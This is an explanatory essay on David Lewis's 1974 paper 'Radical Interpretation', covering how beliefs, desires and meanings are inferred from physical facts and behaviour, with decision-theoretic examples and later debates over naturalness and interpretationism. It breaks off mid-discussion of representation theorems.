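# David Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" and inferring beliefs and desires from behavior

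## What did Lewis ask, and what was his answer in 1974?

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what someone believes, desires and means from facts that do not already mention any of those things. The American philosophers W. V. Quine, his student Donald Davidson, and Princeton's David Lewis (1941–2001) gave the problem its modern form. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system, and nothing else about him in particular. He asked what then settles what Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. Lewis answered with six principles, taken from our everyday understanding of people, which any correct account of Karl must more or less satisfy. The two most important are that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and that they should be the ones we think he ought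 to have, given the life he has led.

### Quine, Davidson and decision theory

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine posed the problem as one of translation. A linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", then tests the guess by pointing at other things, asking "Gavagai?" and noting whether the speaker agrees. But every observation that supports "rabbit" equally supports "undetached rabbit part", because a rabbit is never present without its parts (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*). Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

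Davidson changed the task from translation to interpretation. His interpreter builds a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences would be true. For example, as this speaker uses it, "Es regnet" is true just when it is raining nearby. Her evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. (Kirk Ludwig argues that for Davidson even this is an intermediate stage, which rests on evidence about bare behavior.) But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, and at the start the interpreter knows neither. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson dealt with this by adopting a principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons consistently and mostly believes what she would believe in his place. She can then use these assumptions about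 his beliefs to work out what his sentences mean.

Lewis's paper began as a response to Davidson, according to Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, but it also leans on decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula, for outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

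EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

According to the theory, rational agents choose the act with the highest expected utility. Lewis cited the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version, in which the utility of each outcome is weighted by the agent's credence in that outcome given the act, or P(outcome and act) divided by P(act).

In an invented example, a man at a bus stop assigns a utility of 10 to the bus stopping and 0 to it driving past. His credence that it will stop is 0.9 if he raises his arm and 0.2 if he does not. The expected utility is therefore 9 for raising his arm and 2 for keeping it down, so he should raise it. Decision theory usually derives an act from credences and utilities in this way, but Lewis needed to infer those attitudes from what a person does.

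### Four bodies of fact

Lewis's diagram of the problem has four parts:

- **P**: the facts about Karl as a physical system.
- **Ao**: Karl's beliefs and desires, as expressed in our language.
- **Ak**: the same beliefs and desires, as expressed in Karl's language.
- **M**: the meanings of Karl's expressions, above all the conditions under which his full sentences are true.

Given P, solve for the rest.

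P contains far more information than Quine's linguist had in her record of yeses and noes. It covers Karl's whole physical history, including his movements, the light and sound that reach him, and every particle and field in his body. It also covers what causes what inside him, what he would have done had things gone differently, and even facts of the form "Karl has some inner states or other that stand in such-and-such causal relations". Lewis added that if Karl's body interacts with astral bodies, P includes the physics of astral bodies too.

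Until the interpreter understands Karl's language, Ao and Ak are separate pieces of information. In Lewis's Pig Latin example, whether Karl believes that snow is white is a separate question from whether the sentence "ownsnay isyay itewhay" expresses something he believes. Both sets consist of attitudes that come in degrees and change over time. Lewis considered only belief and desire, and hoped that other attitudes, such as hope and fear, would turn out to be patterns of those two.

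Lewis's question about Karl's attitudes was "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anybody could discover them. The paper describes a "mighty knower" who starts with all of P and reasons to everything else, but only to dramatize the problem, and Lewis was happy to drop the figure. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, think the project fails, but they agree with Lewis that its question is metaphysical and that the interpreter is only a way of presenting it. So it is no objection to Lewis that nobody could ever possess P, or compute anything from it.

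Lewis said his question presupposes that two Karls exactly alike in P could not differ in what they believed, wanted or meant. He called this a minimal materialism, minimal partly because of the astral bodies and partly because P might determine the mental facts even if nobody could state them in the vocabulary of physics.

### Why the constraints come from common sense

To connect P to the other three, Lewis uses what he called our general theory of persons, which is what everyone takes for granted about how beliefs and desires relate to each other, to what people perceive and to what they do. The theory works as a template that becomes a theory of Karl when we fill in particular beliefs, desires and meanings. Most ways of filling it in are wrong because they conflict with the general theory.

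Lewis divided this theory into a definition and an empirical claim. The definition is that a system of beliefs, desires and meanings is whatever system more or less conforms to the principles. The empirical claim, so familiar that nobody bothers to state it, is that nearly every human being has such a system. Because the principles define concepts that everybody shares, everybody must share the principles too. A laboratory finding about the brain might be true and important, but Lewis held that somebody who added it to the definition of belief would be "changing the subject".

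Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defense of Lewis against his commentators, suggests that people know this theory much as speakers know grammar, rather than as a list of proverbs. Speakers follow grammatical rules without being able to state them, and a correct statement may need technical vocabulary. In a 1973 letter that Elliott quotes, Lewis wrote that it would be enough if ordinary people could recognize the principles, once someone had formulated and explained them, as something they had believed all along. Lewis could therefore bar science and still admit decision theory, which he regarded, minus its frills, as an orderly working-out of platitudes about wanting, believing and choosing.

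Lewis would have liked to go further and call the principles analytic, that is, true by virtue of meaning alone. He held back because radical interpretation is supposed to settle, among other things, whether any sentence has a meaning definite enough to be analytic.

### Charity and Rationalization

The Principle of Charity constrains Ao, either by itself or in the light of P. Under this principle, we should interpret Karl as having the beliefs and desires he ought to have. Lewis anticipated the objection that this "ought" is only our opinion. He agreed that it was, and asked whether it would be better to rely on an opinion we do not hold.

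In a crude version of the principle of charity, the interpreter gives Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever the other constraints permit. Lewis thought this uncharitable. Suppose every teacher and book in Karl's childhood told him that a deadly mushroom was harmless. If the interpreter assumed that Karl knew what we know about mushrooms, he would be giving Karl a belief that Karl has no reason to hold. The interpreter should instead take Karl to believe that the mushroom is harmless, as we would have believed in his place.

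Lewis's improved version puts this exactly. Call a way of getting from evidence to beliefs an inductive method, I, and a way of getting from beliefs to particular desires a system of basic values, V. An interpretation of Karl is charitable if there is some single I and some single V such that:

- I, applied to our evidence, yields roughly our beliefs, and applied to Karl's evidence yields roughly the beliefs ascribed to Karl;
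- V, applied to our beliefs, yields roughly our desires, and applied to Karl's beliefs yields roughly the desires ascribed to Karl.

So Karl may differ enormously from us in what he thinks and wants, as long as the differences come from what has happened to him. He must still form beliefs and desires from his experience in the way we do. Elliott points out that Charity therefore also limits the beliefs Karl can have before any evidence comes in, because what a person believes after seeing evidence depends partly on what they believed before. A Karl who began life confident that the future will be unlike the past would draw strange conclusions from ordinary experience, and Charity counts against interpreting anybody that way.

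The principle holds only roughly because upbringing affects more than a person's evidence. It can also change how he reasons and what he wants. For example, Karl may or may not have learned to distrust hasty generalizations, or to like raw eel. Lewis would have included these effects in the principle if common-sense knowledge were enough to explain how training produces them. It probably isn't, so he recommended leaving them out and not applying the principle too strictly.

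The Rationalization Principle also relates Ao to P, but through Karl's behavior. The interpreter must ascribe beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. If Karl's arm goes up at noon, this must be a good thing according to his beliefs and desires at noon. In Lewis's decision-theoretic form, the interpreter divides the ways Karl might behave at a given moment into alternatives, exactly one of which comes true. The one that comes true, according to P, should have the highest expected utility, or tie for the highest, by the credences and desires she has ascribed to him. Those attitudes must be coherent enough for expected utilities to exist.

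"Behavior" here means bodily movement. It includes the paths Karl's fingers follow and the forces they exert, but not his signing a check, because signing involves an intention, and intentions are among the things to be worked out. Lewis allowed a second version of the principle for readers who prefer to rationalize actions such as signing a check, and noted that it fits better with Davidson's account of action. Only the first version starts from P alone.

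Both versions set a high standard, since real people miscalculate. Elliott went through Lewis's writings and found only two places, one of them the 1974 paper, where Lewis used these models without warning that they over-idealize. Still, Lewis asked only that a person conform to the principles "for the most part, more or less", which allows Karl to make mistakes sometimes.

The bus stop example shows why Lewis needed both principles. Karl's arm goes up as the bus approaches. One interpreter says Karl wants the bus to stop and thinks raising his arm will stop it. Another says he dreads the bus stopping (utility −10) and thinks a raised arm waves buses on. On this second account, his credence that the bus will stop is 0.2 if he raises his arm and 0.9 if he doesn't. The expected utilities are then −2 for raising his arm and −9 for keeping it down, so raising it is just as rational as on the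 first account. Rationalization therefore can't decide between the two, but Charity rules out the second if P records that Karl has spent years watching buses stop for raised arms, because no inductive method that gave us our beliefs would lead from that history to the beliefs the second interpreter attributes to him.

This division of labor has a gap. P describes Karl's history in physical terms, as light striking a retina, but applying Charity requires treating that history as evidence *for* something. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpreter cannot apply Charity until she knows the content of Karl's evidence and how probable he took various hypotheses to be given that evidence, which are already facts about his mind. On their reading, only Rationalization lets an interpreter start from non-mental facts, and they complain that Lewis said little about how physical movements reveal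 what a person prefers. The complaint seems fair as a comment on the 1974 text, where Lewis took the physical record of Karl's life to be a record of his evidence without explaining that step.

### The four principles about language

The remaining principles bring in Karl's speech.

The Principle of Truthfulness relates Ao to M. Lewis had argued in *Convention* (1969) that a population has its language by virtue of a convention, which consists of interlocking beliefs and desires. If M makes "Ionlay!" true just when a lion is present, then Karl should want to say "Ionlay!" only when there is a lion, and should believe that his conversational partners want the same. When he hears the word, he should believe that a lion is present, and he should believe that his partners respond to it in the same way. He should also think that they expect all this of him, or at least that they do not expect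 the contrary, and so on for higher-order expectations.

The Principle of Generativity constrains M by itself. Karl's language has infinitely many sentences, so M must assign truth conditions by rules that can be written in a finite space, preferably fairly simple and uniform ones.

The Manifestation Principle relates P to Ak, and slightly to Ao. Karl's beliefs, as expressed in his own language, should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless the attitudes in Ao give him a special reason to deceive or be secretive. Lewis suspected there was a matching principle for desires but could not see how to state it.

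The Triangle Principle relates Ao, M and Ak. If M assigns one of Karl's sentences the same truth condition as one of ours, then Karl believes or desires what they express to the same degree, whichever sentence we use to report it.

Lewis said that some of the six principles might be redundant and that he might well have missed important ones.

### Three orders of attack

Lewis then compared three ways of using the principles to get from P to everything else.

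He built Method 1 around Davidson's procedure, which he treated as the solution to a smaller problem inside his own. Davidson's interpreter starts with the beliefs in Ak, the sentences Karl holds true, and works out the beliefs in Ao together with the meanings in M. To get that far from P, she needs some preliminaries:

1. She gives Karl a provisional Ao by means of Charity.
2. She uses it to set aside occasions when Karl might have a motive to lie, and reads the beliefs in Ak off his dispositions to speak, by Manifestation.
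3. She now faces Davidson's own problem. She adjusts the beliefs in Ao and the meanings in M together, keeping to the Triangle Principle and trading off Charity against Generativity.
4. She brings in the rest of Karl's behavior and uses Rationalization to revise his desires, then carries them over into Ak.
5. She checks whether the revised Ao would have changed her judgments about lying. If so, she goes back to the second step and repeats the process until it settles.

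Lewis doubted that Method 1 was adequate, because it leaves constraints unused. It never uses Truthfulness, and it uses Rationalization only at the fourth step, to constrain Karl's desires but not his beliefs. The way a man walks home is as much evidence of his beliefs as what he says about the route, but Method 1 gets its information about belief almost entirely from speech. It also treats language as evidence of belief and neglects that language is a social practice as well. Lewis suspected that Davidson's smaller problem, taken alone, might be badly indeterminate because it leaves so much out, even if the full problem had a fairly definite solution.

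Davidson would have rejected the charge about Truthfulness, because he held that shared conventions make communication easier but are not essential to it. On his view, if a hearer grasps what a speaker intends a sentence to mean, then that is what it means, whether or not they share a practice. He later attacked Lewis's theory of convention directly, and Bennett reports in *Davidson Review* that Davidson singled out its reliance on regularities of behavior as its weakest point. Whether Method 1 wastes anything by omitting Truthfulness therefore depends on whether meaning rests on convention. The 1974 paper takes that claim from Lewis's earlier work without arguing for it. The charge about Rationalization does not depend on this assumption, and Davidson later accepted something like it. In his work from 1985 and 1990, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe it, the interpreter first applies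 Jeffrey's decision theory to Karl's choices between sentences to find out which sentences Karl holds true.

Method 2, which Lewis favored, goes almost the opposite way. The interpreter first uses Rationalization and Charity together to fill in all of Ao, drawing on P for Karl's movements and his history of evidence. At this stage she treats his speech like any other movement, such as walking or eating. She then takes Karl's attitudes about speech and finds the M that best satisfies Truthfulness and Generativity. Ak follows by the Triangle Principle. Manifestation is not needed as a separate requirement, because if Karl speaks rationally and takes part in a convention of truthfulness, he will normally say what he believes.

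The order follows from Lewis's view of language. He thought Karl's words get their meanings from a web of beliefs and desires about talking, so those beliefs and desires must be in place before the words can have meanings. The first step doesn't require Karl to have a language. Lewis kept this view. Stalnaker quotes a later paper in which Lewis discusses language first because his opponent had framed the problem that way, but says it would be better to start with the attitudes.

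Method 3 is to solve for Ao, Ak and M together, rather than in order, by looking for values that satisfy all six principles at once or strike the best balance among them. Lewis called it a "non-method" but was untroubled by that. If no part of the problem can safely come first, the mighty knower can try every complete interpretation and see which ones fit. The choice of method mattered little to Lewis because he did not want a practical procedure for finding anything out. He cared about the constraints, where they get their authority, and how much they leave open. He was willing to bet that two interpretations with different beliefs and desires would never both fit a complete set of constraints perfectly.

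## How far do the constraints settle on one interpretation?

Lewis's bet allows a good deal of indeterminacy. On the last two pages of the 1974 paper, he conceded that two kinds are probably real and rejected only a third.

Lewis concedes that the constraints may not settle what Karl's individual words mean. Even if M gives the right truth conditions for every full sentence of Karl's, there may be several ways of assigning meanings to the words that yield those truth conditions. An interpreter who takes Karl's word for "rabbit" to mean "undetached rabbit part" can take his "is the same as" to mean "belongs to the same animal as". Karl's sentences about how many rabbits there are will then be true in exactly the same circumstances as before. Lewis thought Quine's examples made it hopeless to deny this indeterminacy, unless something stronger than Generativity constrains the meanings of words.

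Lewis also conceded that there may be no perfect solution, only several compromises. His example was the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Suppose the thief steals things he has no use for. The interpreter can attribute to him a strong desire for them, which makes the thefts rational but his values odd, or attribute ordinary values to him and accept that the thefts are irrational. There may be no fact about which compromise is better.

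Lewis would not accept that two solutions could both satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes, what he wants or when his sentences are true. He had no argument for this position, which he called a "credo". If anyone proved that the known constraints allow two such solutions, he would conclude that some constraint was still missing.

A proof that two perfect solutions fit all the known constraints could not refute Lewis, because he had said in advance that he would take it to show that some constraints were still missing. But he was not free to invent a rule whenever he needed to break a tie, because he required every constraint to come from what people already take for granted about each other. If nobody could find a principle that separated the two solutions and that ordinary people would recognize as their own, his position would start to look like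 stubbornness. Lewis could still ask for more time to search, much as a physicist who sees energy apparently vanish from an experiment looks for an undetected particle.

A bigger weakness is that the credo covers so few people. Nobody reasons and chooses perfectly, so perhaps no interpretation of a real person fits perfectly. The best interpretations of that person would then all be compromises, and Lewis had already allowed that compromises can conflict, without limiting how much. He seems not to have minded. Elliott collects letters and papers in which Lewis said that common sense gives few definite answers about strange cases, and that this is acceptable.

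### The umbrella

Suppose Karl takes an umbrella when he leaves home. Two rival interpretations of his beliefs and desires might be identical except that rain and dry weather are swapped throughout.

| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility: takes it, rain | 6 | 4 |
| Utility: takes it, dry | 4 | 6 |
| Utility: leaves it, rain | 0 | 10 |
| Utility: leaves it, dry | 10 | 0 |
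| Expected utility of taking it | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 2 | 2 |

On reading A, Karl expects rain and hates getting soaked. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2. On reading B, he expects a dry day and most wants to be caught in the rain without an umbrella. The same products are added in the opposite order, so the totals are identical, and nothing he does that morning favors either reading.

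Karl's response to evidence is more informative. Suppose he hears a patter on the roof, and on both readings he considers that sound nine times likelier if it is raining than if it is not. On reading A, his credence in rain rises from 0.8 to 0.97, so taking the umbrella is worth 5.9 to him and leaving it 0.3. On reading B, his credence rises from 0.2 to 0.69, so taking the umbrella is worth 4.6 and leaving it 6.9, and he should go out without it. If he reaches for the umbrella when he hears the patter, that counts against B.

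He does not even have to hear it, as long as he *would* reach for the umbrella if he did. As Elliott points out, a man may fear clowns because he is disposed to run from red noses and silly shoes, even if he never meets a clown. The 1974 principles, as Lewis worded them, dealt only with the evidence Karl had actually received and what he actually did. But the physical facts Lewis allowed himself included what Karl would have done had things gone differently, so Lewis could have used them for a stricter test.

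A defender of reading B can still save it by saying that Karl takes the patter as evidence of dry weather. Suppose Karl thinks the patter is nine times likelier on a dry day, perhaps because he believes that someone hoses the roof. The sound then lowers his credence in rain from 0.2 to 0.03, and the expected utilities are 5.9 for taking the umbrella and 0.3 for leaving it, the same as on reading A. If Karl goes outside and feels drops on his face, the defender can say that Karl takes those as a sign of dry weather too.

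If we carry this all the way through, we interpret Karl as believing that the weather is systematically different from how it seems. This interpretation is ridiculous, but his behavior cannot rule it out. Karl would have exactly the same evidence in a world where it rains and everything seems rainy as in a world where it is dry and everything seems rainy, so his responses to evidence cannot reveal which of the two he believes he is in.

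### Why fit is not enough

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, turned this kind of swap into a general argument. He based interpretation mainly on what he called principles of fit, which match the content of a mental state to its usual causes and effects. For example, a state that counts as an intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. Similarly, a state usually caused by round objects in front of a person is probably the experience of seeing something round.

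To see how much such principles settle, Lewis used a simplified model. It has a probability function P, which from here on no longer stands for the physical facts, and a utility function U. (Lewis wrote C and V. The letters here are Elliott's.) P gives a probability to every possible world, that is, to every complete way things might be, and represents where Karl starts before any evidence comes in. U says how desirable each world is to him. After evidence *e*, his credences are P conditional on *e*, and he values a piece of behavior *b* at:

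value of *b* after *e* = Σ P(w)U(w) / Σ P(w)

Both sums run over the worlds *w* in which Karl receives *e* and does *b*. P and U *fit* Karl if any evidence he might receive would put him in a state that causes behavior at least as valuable, by this measure, as any alternative. In this model, an interpreter who describes Karl's present state by P and U must also describe the state that *e* would put him in by P conditional on *e* and the same U. So she cannot use reading A at one time and reading B at another.

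Call two worlds equivalent if Karl has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. Only evidence and behavior determine which worlds enter the sums, so each sum includes both equivalent worlds or neither. If the interpreter gives each world the other's probability and utility, neither sum changes. Karl's options therefore compare as before, and the new P and U fit him exactly as well as the old.

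But any decent world has some horrible equivalents. In some of them the future is about to stop resembling the past, and in others everything Karl never observes is "horrendously nasty". Suppose he sends money to a hospital that he will never visit. A sensible interpretation might give probability 0.9 and utility 10 to a world where the hospital heals people, and probability 0.1 and utility −10 to an equivalent world where it tortures them. The average is 8. Swapping the two worlds' probabilities and utilities leaves the average unchanged, but under the new interpretation Karl is confident that his money funds torture and is pleased that it does.

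Lewis admitted that his simplifications were "dire". The model leaves out intentions, changes in basic values and the limits of people's logical ability, among other things. He conjectured that adding these back would still not single out one interpretation. The principles about perception do not obviously help either, since they specify what evidence Karl has, which the swaps do not change.

The model also uses a decision rule that Lewis had rejected two years earlier. Under this *evidential* rule, an act's value depends on how good things are likely to be given that the agent performs it. Lewis argued in *Causal decision theory* (1981) that this gives wrong answers in Newcomb's problem and similar cases. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave behind a visible thousand.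 Leaving the thousand is evidence that the million is in the box but does not cause it to be there. Under Lewis's causal rule, the agent should therefore take both boxes, whereas under the evidential rule the agent should leave the thousand.

The choice of decision rule can affect an interpretation. An interpreter who used the evidential rule on a man who took both boxes in Newcomb's problem might have to suppose that he doubted the predictor, when he may only have reasoned causally. The choice of rule makes no difference in the case of Karl's umbrella, provided he regards his decision as neither a cause nor a sign of the weather. Elliott says the difference between the rules shouldn't matter much to Lewis's theory of content, and it doesn't seem to matter much to the underdetermination either. But since the causal rule evaluates each act by what it would bring about, an interpreter using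 it must exchange whole hypotheses about what depends on what, not just single worlds. The umbrella swap already does this by exchanging "it will rain whatever Karl does" with "it will be dry whatever Karl does".

### What humanity adds

Lewis concluded that principles of humanity must supplement fit. These principles favor attitudes we would find reasonable in someone who had lived Karl's life, and they overlap heavily with the Principle of Charity in his 1974 paper. Lewis described three limits of this kind in *Reduction of Mind* (1994).

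The limit on basic desires restricts what a person can want for its own sake. Lewis borrowed the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a basic desire for a saucer of mud, which would be unintelligible. Someone might want the mud for a purpose, such as treating a rash, but that desire would not be basic. The same limit counts against interpreting Karl as someone who enjoys paying for torture.

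Another limit applies to what we can interpret a person as finding plausible before the evidence comes in. The standard example uses the invented word "grue", which describes anything that is green and has been examined before a certain date, or is blue and has not. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Yet we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, not blue, and we should interpret Karl as expecting the same. The limit also rules out interpreting Karl as someone who hears a patter on the roof, feels drops on his face and infers that it is dry.

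The remaining limit is on the contents of beliefs and desires. In 1983, Lewis gave the example of a person who seems to want a long life. The interpreter should not instead attribute to him a desire for a long life if he was not born on a Monday, and for a life lasting an even number of weeks if he was. Lewis explained this limit through *naturalness*, an objective difference between properties that mark real similarities, such as electric charge, and gerrymandered ones that group unlike things together. Natural properties are more eligible than gerrymandered ones to be what somebody is thinking about.

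Lewis applied this to a puzzle that Saul Kripke had drawn from Wittgenstein. The puzzle is why a person doing sums intends to add rather than to "quadd", which gives the same results as adding for small numbers but always gives 5 once the numbers get large enough. Her past sums fit either intention, and she may have no settled disposition about enormous numbers. Lewis answered that she intends to add by default, because adding is the more natural operation. She could intend to quadd, but she would have to make a special effort, for instance by deciding to take up quadding to tease philosophers.

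So the limits are presumptions that evidence can defeat, but it is less clear how much evidence that takes. Elliott says humanity serves mainly to break ties between interpretations that fit equally well, while Lewis wrote of weighing fit and humanity together. The difference matters if Karl forgets his umbrella one wet Tuesday. An interpreter could make this rational by attributing to him a basic desire to get wet on that particular Tuesday. If explaining away every lapse like this improved fit, and humanity only broke ties, the perverse interpretation would win. Lewis needs either to let humanity outweigh a small gain in fit, or to say that an interpretation loses no fit by allowing for ordinary forgetfulness. The second answer suits his view that common sense expects people to be only roughly rational.

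### The dispute over naturalness

Many philosophers know this part of Lewis's work as a theory of what words mean. Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* describes an "orthodox" reading of Lewis, on which a predicate means the most natural property that roughly fits how people use it. Others call this view magnetism, because it treats natural properties as if they attracted our words.

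The orthodox reading comes from Lewis's 1983 paper, which replied to Hilary Putnam. Putnam had argued that if words need only refer to whatever makes our total theory true, then almost any world can make almost any consistent theory true. Lewis replied that words must also refer to reasonably natural things. Putnam held that any such restriction is "just more theory", made of words that also need interpreting. But Lewis required an interpretation to obey the restriction, not to make our statement of the restriction true. Stalnaker finds this wholly persuasive, but he doubts that a solution designed for sentences will work for thoughts unless thoughts are something like sentences, which Lewis declined to assume.

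Schwarz argued in *Against magnetism* (2014) that there is no evidence Lewis ever held the theory about words. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride have since offered what they call decisive evidence that he did. Schwarz rejected this in *Lewis on magnetism*, replying that on Lewis's convention-based account, a community's beliefs and expectations already fix whatever definite meaning its language has. Elliott treats naturalness as one factor among several and mostly a distraction. Williams argued in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2005) that the appeal to naturalness is well motivated but has severe limitations.

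Schwarz's reading of how words get their meaning fits the order of explanation Lewis favored in 1974, from attitudes to language. Naturalness is harder to play down in Lewis's account of thought. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis states flatly that we have no notion how to solve the problem of interpretation if all properties are equally eligible. His point was about what content is, rather than about whether human brains happen to favor natural properties. On his view, for a thought to have a certain content is for a high-scoring interpretation to assign it that content, and naturalness is part of the score.

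Whether Lewis needed so strong a claim depends on whether the limit on plausibility needs further justification. If common sense can simply treat it as reasonable to expect green emeralds and unreasonable to expect grue ones, the limit will exclude many perverse interpretations without any theory of properties. If there must be a reason why green is the sensible expectation, naturalness is the obvious candidate, and much of the principle of humanity depends on it.

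Either way, the principle of humanity excludes only perverse interpretations. Lewis's argument works just as well for two ordinary worlds. Suppose Karl has had evidence both ways about whether his late grandmother preferred him or his sister, and will never find out. On one interpretation, he thinks he was probably the favorite, and is glad. Swapping the two worlds gives another interpretation, on which he thinks his sister probably was, and is glad of that. Both attitudes are normal in a grandson, so the principle doesn't exclude either interpretation.

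Karl often says "She loved me best," but on Lewis's preferred method the interpreter can't use his words to settle which attitudes he has, because she treats speech as mere movement until she has fixed them. If she has settled on the swapped attitudes, Truthfulness will favor reading the sentence as meaning that his sister was the favorite. That would make his grammar irregular, because "me" refers to Karl in everything else he says. Generativity counts against such irregularity, but it can affect what she says about his beliefs only if she works out his language and attitudes together, as in Method 3, the "non-method" that Lewis was prepared to fall back on.

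## Did Lewis think that having a belief is just being best interpreted as having it?

Many philosophers read Lewis as an interpretationist, who holds that having a belief or desire is just being correctly interpretable as having it. His 1974 paper can easily be read this way. But he later insisted that beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behavior, and that they get their content from what such states normally do in creatures of the same kind. On that view, a person can have a belief that the best interpretation of that person alone would leave out. Some well-known objections to Lewis work only against interpretationism.

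### The interpretationist reading

In 1974, Lewis treated the interpretation that best satisfies his principles as correct by definition. His preferred method worked out all of Karl's beliefs and desires from Karl's movements and history of evidence, without requiring any particular state of Karl's brain to be, say, the belief that the bus is coming. In a 1980 passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis similarly wrote, roughly, that a set of credences is yours because you are disposed to act in ways that they would rationalize.

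Interpretationism is attractive because of its scope. In Imperfect Cognitions' *the nature of representation interview* (2015), Robert Williams said that interpretationism, if it worked, would explain all content and not just special cases. A rival approach holds that a thought is about tomatoes because tomatoes normally cause it. That may work for objects people can see and touch, but it is harder to extend to the word "of", or to a physicist's beliefs about things far removed from perception and action.

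Williams (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, developed the idea into a theory with three layers: perception and intentional action at the bottom, then belief and desire, then language. Williams explains what perception and intentional action are about in terms of functions, in roughly the sense in which a heart has the function of pumping blood. Pautz, in a review also titled *The Metaphysics of Representation*, gives a first approximation of the theory of belief and desire, on which the correct assignment is the one that most rationalizes the agent, given her perceptual evidence and her dispositions to act. At the bus stop, for example, the facts at the bottom layer are that Karl sees a bus and means to raise his arm. The interpreter then looks for the beliefs and desires that make this most reasonable.

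### Lewis's corrections

When Lewis reprinted the article in *Philosophical Papers* (1983), he added a postscript calling his original question "unduly individualistic". His example was a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in 58Cs generally. If one 58C had a defect that made the state do something different, someone who examined only that machine would have no reason to think that the state stored that number. But the machine would still be a 58C, and Lewis thought we would rightly say that it had 6099241494 in register 17.

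Lewis thought the same could be true of people. Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that generally plays the role of desiring fame in human beings, even if it plays some other role in him. The interpreter therefore needs a scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states, and she must judge it by its overall fit with Karl, other humans and the ways they all might have been. If the best scheme fits Karl badly, he still has the attitudes it assigns to him.

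This makes Karl's desires depend partly on what causes what in other people. Lewis was drawn to the opposite idea, that Karl's mental states depend only on Karl, but saw no way to respect it fully while allowing for exceptions like the faulty calculator. He compromised by allowing exceptions only if most cases are normal.

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis called himself a "robust realist about beliefs and desires". A behaviorist asks which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of how Karl is disposed to behave, whereas Lewis asked which would make the best sense of the behavior that one of Karl's inner states tends to cause. These questions can have different answers for a woman with total and incurable paralysis. She has no dispositions to behave, so the behaviorist has nothing to interpret. Lewis could still say that she wants a drink, because her brain is in the state that normally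 makes humans go to the tap.

### How much of the dispute is about a word?

Elliott argues that Lewis was an analytic functionalist, who defined mental states by the causal roles that common sense gives them. He reconstructs the theory in four steps:

1. State what people take for granted about how beliefs, desires, experiences and intentions normally affect each other and behavior, and about which beliefs and desires are reasonable.
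2. Turn this into a definition of all those states together that uses no mental vocabulary.
3. Find the physical states that come close enough to playing the defined roles in Karl's kind.
4. See which of those physical states Karl is in.

On this account, contents are labels that we assign to Karl's inner states to keep track of what those states do. Similarly, physicists assign numbers to temperatures because the relations between the numbers mirror the relations between the temperatures, but boiling water does not represent the number 100.

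According to Elliott, Lewis already held this view before 1983 and did not reach it by correcting himself that year. His first publication, in 1966, allowed that a paralyzed person can be in pain by appealing to what her state typically does in others of her kind. In a 1974 letter, he told the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker that functionalists need the same appeal to allow that an amputated brain can have experiences. Lewis later said that in responding to Davidson in 1974 he "went rather too far in granting undisputed common ground". Elliott concludes that the principles of interpretation were only a way of presenting a theory about causal roles.

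One sentence in the 1983 postscript suggests that this conclusion is too simple. Lewis wrote there that the best scheme is "ipso facto correct", and that what makes someone desire fame is that the best scheme for his kind gives him that desire. This is an interpretationist's formula with the words "for your kind" added. Elliott grants that Lewis was an interpretationist if the word means only that standards of rationality help to define belief and desire, but he thinks the label is too vague to be of much use. Lewis himself wrote in 1994 that he did not know whether he was a functionalist, because philosophers disagreed about what the term meant.

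So the dispute is only partly verbal. Whatever we call the view that Karl's own evidence and behavior settle his attitudes, Lewis rejected it. If it were true, Lewis would have been wrong about the paralyzed woman and about a Karl who resembles the defective calculator.

Lewis still kept part of interpretationism. In the earlier example of the man who sends money to a hospital he will never visit, everything his inner state does, or would do, fits both the belief that the hospital heals people and the perverse belief that it tortures them. In another passage that Elliott quotes, from 1983, Lewis said that believing something consists partly in the role of an inner state and partly in the eligibility of the content. The man's state therefore counts as a belief that the hospital heals people because the better interpretation assigns it that content, and not because of its causal role alone.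 To this extent, the interpretationists have read Lewis correctly.

### Do preferences reveal beliefs and desires?

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's *Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that the best case for radical interpretation depends on a representation theorem, and that no existing theorem is adequate for this purpose. A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences among options or possibilities obey certain axioms, there are credences and utilities such that he prefers one thing to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. A typical axiom is that if he prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, he prefers tea to water. Some theorems also prove that only one set of credences fits his preferences. An interpreter who knew all of Karl's preferences could then calculate what he believes and how much he wants things.

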